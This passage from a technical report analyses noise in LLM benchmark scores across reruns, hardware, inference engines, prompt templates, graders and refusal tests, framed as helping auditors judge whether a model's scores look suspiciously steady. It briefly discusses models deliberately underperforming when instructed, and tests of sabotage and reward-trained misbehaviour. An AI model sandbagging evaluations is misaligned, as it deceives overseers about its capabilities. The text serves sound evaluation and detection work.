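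These figures roughly fit the rule of thumb that rerun variance is half the binomial variance. The rule predicts a standard deviation of 3.2 points on AA-LCR-Ar, 2.0 on AraDiCE-Culture and 0.2 on ArabicMMLU. The measured AraDiCE-Culture figure is lower than predicted, but with three runs for each of six models, the gap could easily be chance.

Individual standard deviations vary far more than these averages. On ArabicMMLU, the standard deviation was 0.24 points for the 3.7-billion-parameter model and 0.03 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Chance is enough to explain this difference. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 points, three runs will produce an estimate of 0.03 or less about once in 45 attempts, and the same table contains more than 130 results, so a few estimates this low would be expected.

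Averaging several answers to each item reduces the spread further. Gkountouras and colleagues evaluated fixed models with three sampling seeds on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. By the same rule of thumb, a model that solves a third of the problems should have a rerun standard deviation of about 6 points. Averaging 32 independent answers per problem divides this by the square root of 32, which leaves about 1.1 points. The measured values were 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME and 0.2 to 0.8 on the 83 AMC problems. Averaging does not reduce question-sampling error, and the 95% interval for the improvement from the paper's training method on AIME still ran from 5.3 to 19.8 points.

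Helcig and Jaggi ran LLaDA-8B with five seeds on 600 problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and drew ten answers per problem. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a blank response and fills in its tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. With ordinary independent sampling, the average accuracy of the ten answers had a standard deviation of 0.33 points across seeds.

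| Test | Items | Answers averaged per item | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | Rough equivalent for one answer per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, *Jais 3* | about 14,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.03–0.24 | 0.03–0.24 |
| AraDiCE-Culture, *Jais 3* | 180 | 1 | 3 | 0.6–2.6 | 0.6–2.6 |
| AA-LCR-Ar, *Jais 3* | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2.1–4.2 | 2.1–4.2 |
| GSM8K subset, Helcig and Jaggi | 600 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
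| AMC 2023, Gkountouras and colleagues | 83 | 32 | 3 | 0.2–0.8 | 1–5 |
| AIME 2024, Gkountouras and colleagues | 30 | 32 | 3 | 0.7–1.2 | 4–7 |

To a reader who didn't know the number of answers per item, the AIME results would look steadier than those on a test six times as long. A fair comparison of a suspect model's spread with published figures requires converting both to the same design.

With majority voting, unlike averaging, the evaluator marks only the most common of the ten answers, so each problem again contributes a single pass or fail. The result is very stable when one answer is clearly the most common, but a close vote can go either way. Helcig and Jaggi found that voted accuracy varied more between seeds than average accuracy did in every configuration. The gap was largest for their own sampler, which discourages repetition among the ten answers. Its voted accuracy had a standard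 deviation of 1.08 points, compared with 0.41 for its average accuracy. With twice as many generation steps, the standard deviation of voted accuracy fell to 0.23. Much of that drop may be chance, because one seed scored 80.9% with fewer steps while the other four scored between 78.1% and 78.9%. Without that seed, the standard deviation would have been 0.4.

Repeated attempts at a problem give different answers more often as temperature rises. In another of their experiments, two answers to the same problem disagreed 15% of the time at temperature 0.6, 25% at 1.0 and 51% at 2.0. At 3.0 they disagreed 89% of the time, but only 17% of answers were correct, so most disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, which don't change the score. Rerun variance therefore rises with temperature only up to a point, then falls as the model gets nearly every problem wrong.

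### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Reruns at temperature zero can still differ, because computers round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model calculates its token probabilities from long sums, so the last digits of those probabilities depend on the order of addition.

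The order of the additions changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, can calculate whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds up the parts. A common explanation is instead that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and got exactly the same result every time.

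To measure how much outputs vary at temperature zero, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, sending the same request 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

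The team then replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

The experiment shows that responses vary at temperature zero, but it didn't grade them, so it doesn't show how much a test score would vary. Two differently worded responses can both be right, so the 80 different texts may not produce 80 different scores. Long responses are more likely to vary than short ones, because each additional token is another chance for a near tie. The effect may be negligible for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers.

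### Hardware and numerical precision

Batch size is one of several conditions that can change the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also varied the type and number of GPUs while running models at temperature zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens. This reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the 9% figure comes from AIME 2024, where one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, so the variation amounts to a few problems. In the same experiments, reasoning models' responses to practically every problem diverged within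 about the first 100 tokens.

Higher precision makes a rounding difference much less likely to reverse the order of two tokens, because 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant decimal digits while bfloat16 keeps only two or three. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and recommend 32-bit precision for greedy decoding. To save memory, their software stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

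The Thinking Machines fix removes variation within one type of GPU, but a different type can still give different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* proposes making results bit-for-bit identical across GPU types by restricting the arithmetic to operations with standardised rounding. Until such methods are common, an evaluator who changes hardware partway through a set of runs should treat the runs before and after the change as separate sets.

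### Differences between inference engines

Pape and colleagues measured how much the inference engine alone can change a score. They compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library, the reference implementation, on five models and four tests. They ran each configuration with 12 seeds. All runs used greedy decoding, one type of GPU, 16-bit precision and a batch size of one.

Many of these setups were deterministic. Two of the engines, SGLang and Ollama, gave the same score for all 12 seeds on the mathematics, science and programming tests, whichever model they ran. On a third engine, vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions. Scores on the fourth test, SimpleQA Verified, which asks factual questions, varied slightly on every engine, probably because of noise in the scoring rather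 than in the models.

A repeatable score can still be badly wrong. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 61.9% on Ollama and 78.5% on the reference implementation, and neither score changed between seeds. Repeating only the Ollama runs would therefore not reveal the 16.6-point gap.

Most of that gap came from default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker even when the researchers supplied the complete prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects presumably overlap. An evaluator who logs the tokens that reach the model, not just the prompt text, would catch the added marker.

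The remaining differences are numerical and smaller. Engines often save time by reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Turning this off raised the same model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions, on Ollama and lowered it by one question on another engine. LMDeploy is truly random when two tokens are exactly tied, because its choice depends on the outcome of a race between parallel calculations. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.

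Score differences also understate how many answers change. Ollama and the reference implementation gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, but their scores differed by only 16.6 points. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other in the score, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect it.

The gaps between engines persisted at temperature 0.7 and on a different type of GPU. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, using three models, five frameworks and six tests. They also found that the effect depends strongly on the model and is larger on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of social bias, so a single correction factor for each engine would not work.

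Readers can rarely tell from published results which inference engine was used. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, and only 36% of them named the engine. A comparison set built from published scores may therefore mix engines without anyone knowing. If so, its scores will vary more than those from reruns of a single model on a single engine, and an honest model's scores could look suspiciously steady by comparison.

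### Noise between separately trained models

A comparison set of separately trained models has the same problem. Training also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two models trained from the same recipe can score differently even if each gives identical answers on every rerun.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed, and tested each version on 1,000 items with greedy decoding. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the paper's sampling error of 3.4 points is the half-width of a 95% interval, as the notation normally implies, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation from training would then be closer to 2.5 times that figure than to twice it, though three runs are too few to distinguish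 the two ratios.

The low score also looks more like an occasional training failure than ordinary run-to-run variation. That version did not use the requested answer format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.4 would describe such a process poorly. By the paper's calculation, which assumes that standard deviation is accurate, detecting its largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would require about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would require about 40.

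Training noise can be much smaller. Three versions of the model that Gkountouras and colleagues trained on AMC problems scored within 0.7 points of each other, a spread that sampling noise alone could produce. The scores of four versions trained on AIME problems had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, while reruns of just one of them had a standard deviation of 1.2. Because variances add, subtracting 1.2² from 1.7² and taking the square root gives a training standard deviation of about 1.2 points, though with so few runs this is only a rough estimate. Unless an evaluator averages many answers or decodes greedily, the spread between retrained models includes some rerun variance.

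Few teams can afford to train a large model repeatedly. *Signal and Noise*, which builds on earlier evidence that starting weights and data order affect scores, tested whether a single training run could be used to estimate this noise. It trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across tests, the noise from each source correlated strongly with the variation between the last checkpoints, or saved versions, of a single run. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. On ARC Challenge, a science test, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of one such model differed by up to 1.7 points. Developers can therefore identify noisy tests from a single run, although the correlation does not show that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between runs.

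An auditor can't use any of these figures to judge reruns of one finished model. The three models in the Greek study decode greedily, so their scores would hardly change when tested again. If the auditor took the study's 4.4 points as normal variation, any of these models would look far too consistent.

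## Measuring the noise from prompt format and from the grader

To measure the noise from the prompt format and from the grader, an evaluator has to vary each one deliberately while holding the rest of the test constant. Rerunning the test unchanged can't measure the effect of the prompt template, because every run uses the same one. It can also miss grader errors. If a grader marks a certain kind of refusal as harmful every time it appears, the error repeats in every run and the scores stay similar.

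### A crossed design

A crossed design puts every item into every template. The model answers each prompt several times, and the grader grades each saved response several times. With 200 items, four templates, five responses per prompt and three grades per response, this gives 4,000 responses and 12,000 grades.

The repeats at each level let the evaluator separate the sources of noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses a related design for benchmarks scored by language models, notes that the noise floor cannot be calculated from an experiment with one grading per response. With a single grading, the evaluator cannot tell whether an odd verdict is due to chance or is one the grader would consistently give that response.

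The calculation starts with the gradings and works outwards. Suppose each verdict is 0 or 1 and the average score is 80%.

1. For grading noise, take the variance of the three verdicts on each response and average it over all responses. Say this gives 0.020.
2. For sampling noise, average the three verdicts on each response, then take the variance of the five averages for each item under each template. Say the mean of these variances is 0.0567. Some of that is grading noise that three gradings did not average away (0.020/3, or 0.0067). Subtracting it leaves 0.050.
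3. A template may help on some items and hurt on others. To measure this, take each item's average under each template, subtract the item's overall average and the template's overall average, and add back the grand average. Square the remainders, add them up and divide by (200 − 1) × (4 − 1). Say this gives 0.0313. The noise left in each average is 0.0567/5, or 0.0113, so the item-by-item template effect is 0.020.
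4. For the template's effect on the whole test, take the variance of the four template scores, say 0.00056. Subtracting 0.0313/200 leaves 0.0004, a standard deviation of 2 points.

A 0/1 verdict with an average of 80% has a total variance of 0.16, so differences between items account for the remaining 0.0696. The last three columns of the table give the variance of a 200-item score, in squared points, for three ways of repeating the test.

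| Source | Variance of one verdict | Regrade saved responses | Rerun with the same template | Rerun with a new template each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0696 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Template, whole test | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Template, item by item | 0.0200 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sampling | 0.0500 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grading | 0.0200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.1600 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | | 1.0 point | 1.9 points | 2.9 points |

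The template's effect on the whole test makes up only 0.25% of the variance of a single verdict, but nearly half the variance between runs that use different templates, because it shifts all 200 items together. A percentage of variance "explained" by format is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which variance it refers to.

Analysts usually estimate all the components at once with a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats some factors as random draws from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models of this kind for benchmark evaluation. Messing treats items and templates as random because an evaluator could have drawn others, but temperature and the choice of model as fixed because evaluators normally pick those deliberately.

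Four templates are too few to estimate the template effect well. The four template scores in the example have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but if template scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.3 to 8.8 points. An evaluator with a limited budget should add templates before adding gradings.

### When format belongs in the null

A null model for a set of runs should include template variance only if the template changed between those runs. If several teams report scores for the same model on the same test, and each picked one template from many possible ones, their scores differ partly because of format. In the example, the null model should then use a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If one team made every run with the same template, it should use 1.9 points. The pass probabilities should then also come from runs with that template,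 because another template could make different items easy.

Including template variance in the null model for runs that share a template can make an honest model look suspicious. Suppose 20 such runs have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, exactly as expected. If the null model includes template variance and so predicts 2.9 points, a spread that small would have a probability of only about 1%. Using the spread of published scores as the null carries the same risk, because those scores usually come from different templates and engines.

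Wang counts prompt formatting as a possible source of noise between reruns. Formatting does add such noise if the test program draws a new template for every item in every run. In the example, this would produce a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

Prompt format matters for claims about a model's general performance even when every run uses the same template. An evaluator who reports that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests presumably means that it does so under any sensible wording, so the confidence interval should include template variance as well as question-sampling error.

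For agents, Messing treats the harness (the system prompt, the tools and the loop that runs the model) as a kind of template. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, bases its intervals only on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs when Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and differences between harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals are too narrow to rank models reliably, but they are close to what an auditor needs to judge reruns under one harness.

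### How much format changes scores

Early studies reported that prompt format had very large effects. According to Messing, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting choices alone, including letter case, spacing and separators, could produce a 76-point spread in accuracy. That is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it is a poor guide to the typical difference between two reasonable templates. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) called for testing models with many prompts instead of one.

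*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on newer models by altering the questions in eight common tests without changing the right answers. Some alterations introduced typos or split words. Others added padding characters at either end of the prompt, added context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. A language model judge checked 2,400 of the riskiest alterations and found only five that removed information needed for the answer.

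For each type of change, Romanou and colleagues measured the drop from the original score to the worst variant, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 6.5 points with changes to words and 0.4 with paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 9.4 points with changes to words, 21.6 with padding and zero with paraphrases. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models 63% of the time.

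They also split the variance of the 0/1 outcomes into variance between items and variance within items across the variants. The within-item variance was roughly half the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. If a test program drew a new variant for every item in every run, these shares would equal the ratio of rerun variance to binomial variance.

These figures overstate the effect of ordinary template choice for two reasons. First, Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so the within-item part also contains sampling noise, and they describe it as an upper bound. Sampling could account for much of that part in models that did not decode greedily, since Wang's typical figure for sampling alone is also about half. Second, the alterations were so crude that few evaluators would use the resulting templates. By default, each word had a 50% chance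 of a typo, and padding added five characters to each end of the prompt. The results for paraphrases are a better guide to the choices evaluators make.

Messing found much smaller effects on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Average accuracy across four reasonable templates ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, with a standard deviation between templates of under one point. For 200 questions at this accuracy, the usual rule of thumb gives a rerun standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so changing the template between runs would raise it only to about 2 points. These accuracies are averages over three models, so a single model could vary more.

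On MMLU, Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to the prompt, while Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half to it. But Messing divides by the uncertainty in an average score, most of which comes from the choice of questions, and Romanou and colleagues divide by the variance of single outcomes.

Results also depend heavily on which templates the experiment includes. Messing tried a fifth MMLU template that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the template because the variants have to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same, or the experiment measures the effects of a broken test.

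*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) drew enough samples to separate prompt effects from sampling noise. The researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 responses to each prompt from each model. They counted the ideas and used a program to score their originality.

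| Share of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses to one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

An auditor usually looks at a single model, so the first row does not apply. The two rows that involve the prompt account for 82% of the remaining variance in originality but only 31% of that in the number of ideas. Whether format or sampling matters more therefore depends on what the evaluator scores, even when the prompts and responses are the same. A safety test with several outcome measures, such as refusal and harmfulness, may need a separate null for each.

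The large share for originality comes mainly from prompts that changed the request, for instance by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Rewording the basic prompt, reordering it or adding spelling errors left originality about the same. This agrees with the small effects of paraphrasing in *Brittlebench*, though Haase and colleagues tested only one creative task.

### The order of answer options

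On multiple-choice tests, format includes the order of the options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled the options in 20-option questions, which changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options that the model had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of the answers, respectively. A simple preference for certain letters cannot explain this second result, because the plausible options kept their original positions and letters.

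Average scores move much less. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) shuffled the options in six sets of medical questions, and the average accuracy of two models changed by less than one point. The largest change for DeepSeek V3 was 0.32 points. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out, as they do with the differences between inference engines.

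*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) also found that accuracy and sensitivity to option order can change independently. It tested every cyclic rotation of the answer options and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed. A GPT model's choices on MMLU became much more stable with one prompting method, but its accuracy did not clearly change.

Option order, like the template, adds rerun variance only if the test program changes it between runs. Suppose the program reshuffles every item's options in every run, and 17.8% of answers change between any two runs. Even if every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the standard deviation of the score on 200 items would be only 2.1 points.

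None of these models had a known reason to hide anything, so sensitivity to option order is normal in honest models. Small models also favored certain answer positions when researchers told them to underperform, so an auditor needs to know how strong the normal sensitivity is before treating such a preference as a sign of deliberate underperformance.

### Regrading saved responses

A rerun produces new responses and new verdicts, so a change in the score could come from either. To isolate the grader's noise, the evaluator saves the responses from one run and sends them to the grader again with the same instructions and settings. Any difference between the two sets of verdicts comes from the grader.

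Individual verdicts often change when a model judges the same text again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge the same texts three times each. They measured agreement across each model's three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the models chose the better of two conversations, Qwen 3 was again the most consistent, but it reached the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

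The totals were much steadier. On the summaries, Qwen 3's accuracy against human labels had a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, and even Llama 3.1's was only 2.1. Stable totals don't show that a grader is reliable on individual responses, because its errors on different responses are largely independent and partly cancel in the average.

The instability is concentrated in a few hard cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each choose the better response in 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs. Yagubyan randomised which response came first, so the average includes any preference for the first position. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of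 similar quality, so the average would probably be lower on clearer cases.

Lowering the grader's temperature removes most of this noise. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that regrading gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) graded 30 saved responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The grader's average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures.

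Even small grader noise can matter when models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, regraded 200 responses per task ten times. The 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models.

Different graders often disagree more than one grader does with itself. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.51. Agreement was much higher in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained on rewards for misbehaviour, which had a judge from another model family rescore the harmfulness of responses to 300 requests. Kappa was 0.88, and between 0.88 and 0.99 on the study's other measures. Agreement depends on the graders and on how many responses are borderline, so a figure from one test doesn't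 apply to another.

Messing measured both kinds of disagreement on AILuminate, a safety test that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Three judge models graded 141 responses from four chatbots, using five versions of the grading prompt and eight repeats. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated gradings by the same judge accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. The judges agreed on most responses and differed mainly on the about 6% where it was unclear whether a refusal was adequate.

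In this example, repeating the same grading barely improves the estimate. Using three judges and three grading prompts, without repeats, reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running the whole experiment reduced it by only a further 5% at 120 times the cost. The repeats are still necessary for a null model of reruns, because an evaluator who keeps one judge throughout will see only the noise that repeats measure.

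### Random error and consistent bias

A grader's errors have a random part, which changes when it grades the same response again, and a consistent part, which stays the same. Only the random part adds variance when an evaluator regrades saved responses. For example, a grader that takes ten points off every response lowers every run's score by ten points and leaves the differences between runs unchanged.

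A grader's consistent bias can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays at least three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays. Yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so the usual check of correlation with human grades would not have revealed the gap. Averaging repeated gradings made the scores stable but did not make them accurate.

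*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separately reports how often three gradings agree exactly and how well they match human scores. An auditor should do the same, because a wide gap between a grader's scores and human labels doesn't predict how much the grader's scores will vary across reruns.

The instructions and context given to a grader can also cause consistent errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that changing the context shifted a model's ratings by 69 to 85 points, and that prestige cues shifted them by 12 to 13 points. It argues that such large, systematic shifts should not count as random noise. If a test program gives the grader the same context in every run, rerunning it will not reveal these shifts.

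Grader bias adds variance if the grader changes between runs. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. Changing the version shifted the average score in every pair, by up to 133 points. If a provider replaced the grader halfway through a set of runs, the scores would shift even if the tested model behaved the same. Sunkavalli recommends regrading a fixed set of saved responses on a schedule. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts.

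The same problem arises if an auditor uses one grader for the suspect model and another for the comparison set. A grader may also be unusually lenient towards one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that only adding graders, not adding items, reduces this kind of error.

### The floor that a noisy grader sets

Random grading errors make scores vary between runs even if the tested model behaves identically in every run. Suppose a model responds safely to each of 500 harmful requests, and the grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response. The number of flags then has a mean of 500 × 0.01 = 5 and a variance of 500 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 4.95, so its standard deviation is about 2.2.

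Under these assumptions, the probability of a run with no flags is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Ten such runs in a row have a probability of around 1 in 10²², so they need an explanation. Results that are too even can also be suspicious. Four, five and six flags are the most likely counts, but all ten runs would fall in that range only about once in 1,000 attempts.

The explanation may be that the grader's errors are not random. A 1% error rate against human labels is an average, and very different patterns of error can produce the same average.

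| Grader errors on 500 safe responses | Expected flags | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs have the same count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response flagged 1% of the time | 5 | 2.2 | 13% |
| Ten responses flagged half the time, the rest never | 5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| Five responses flagged every time, the rest never | 5 | 0 | 100% |

If the grader flags response i with probability qᵢ, the variance of the number of flags is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), the same formula as for the item-level null. In the last row, every qᵢ is 0 or 1, so this variance is zero and there is no floor. Identical counts in every run would then be evidence that the grader is consistent, but not evidence about the model.

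Ten runs without a flag also have ordinary explanations. The 1% figure may have been measured on long, ambiguous responses, while these 500 may be short refusals that the grader never gets wrong. The test program may also grade each response three times and take the majority verdict. If errors are independent across the three gradings, this reduces the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.03%, and ten runs without flags then happen about 23% of the time.

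Regrading the responses from the suspect runs gives a noise floor for those runs. This floor can differ between topics. In Messing's repeated gradings, the average variance of a verdict across repeats was 0.001 for responses about specialised advice and 0.033 for responses about sex crimes. On 500 responses, these values would give standard deviations of 0.7 and 4.1 flags. These estimates are rough because the experiment used only 36 prompts across 12 hazard categories.

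Regrading can also make the floor look lower than it is. A deterministic grader, such as the one AILuminate has used since version 1.2, should return the same verdict for the same text, so regrading would give a floor of zero. But a model that samples its responses will word its refusals differently on each run. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe wordings, and any item can produce such a wording, the number of flags will still vary by about 2.2 between runs. In the crossed design, this variation appears under sampling, although the grader causes it. To identify it, the evaluator needs human labels for several responses to the same items, including responses the grader did not flag.

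## How much refusal and other safety scores vary between runs

Small open models often refuse a harmful request on one run and grant it on another, yet their overall refusal scores change by only about a point. Tests of agents and of misbehaviour such as sabotage tend to have fewer trials and rates further from 0% or 100%, so their scores can change much more between runs.

### Refusals in four open models

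*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how often a model changes its response to the same harmful request. The revised version of October 2026 covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen gave each model 876 requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench, and generated 20 responses to each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

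A prompt flips if its label changes at least once. Over all 20 responses, the flip rate was 18.4% for Gemma 3 and between 26% and 28% for the other three models. Some of those flips come from changes in temperature. The table gives the flip rates over five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
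| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. A prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time flips in about 23% of sets of five runs and 64% of sets of 20.

The flips at temperature zero come partly from the hardware and partly from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so on 17.6%. The judge, Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and gave identical texts different labels on 1 of those 643 Llama prompts and 9 of those 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts. Larsen attributes at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero to the judge. If the rate on those 154 prompts held for all 876, the judge would account for about 51 of the 81.

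Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. Llama 70B agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of 35,005 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. In most of the disagreements, Llama 70B counted the response as a refusal and Haiku did not, so the refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama 70B and 80.4% with Haiku. The flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with Llama 70B as the judge and 27.3% with Haiku.

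The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. With three labels, the flip rate across all 20 responses averaged 24.9% over the four models. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. Many of the flips with three labels are therefore between refusal and partial compliance.

### Borderline and copyright prompts

With Llama 70B as the judge, 68% of prompts got the same label for all 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's responses. For another 17.7%, the labels varied but at least 16 of the 20 agreed. Larsen calls the remaining 14.3%, about 125 prompts, unstable.

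About 100 of these unstable prompts ask for copyrighted material, which is 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts in the test. By comparison, 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm were unstable. The model complied fully in 45.9% of its responses to copyright prompts but in only 5.9% of its responses overall. If both figures use the same labels, nearly all of its full compliance was with copyright requests. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A refusal test without such prompts would probably have far fewer flips.

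The categories are rough because Larsen assigned them by matching keywords. The unstable prompts about copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, more than the total of 125, so some prompts probably fall into two categories.

Within each model, prompts that the model complied with more often were also less stable (rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70). This correlation is partly arithmetic, because a prompt that the model always refuses is perfectly stable. On a test where the model usually refuses, any compliance therefore makes a prompt less stable.

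A single response can misrepresent how a model usually responds to a prompt. Larsen found that one response from Llama 3.1 8B gets the same label as the majority of all 20 responses to that prompt 92.5% of the time. It matches the majority of the five responses at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These same-temperature figures are somewhat inflated because the response is one of the five that form the majority. Even if a model had a 50% chance of refusing a prompt, a response would match the majority of its own set of five 69% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

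### Why many flips can leave a steady score

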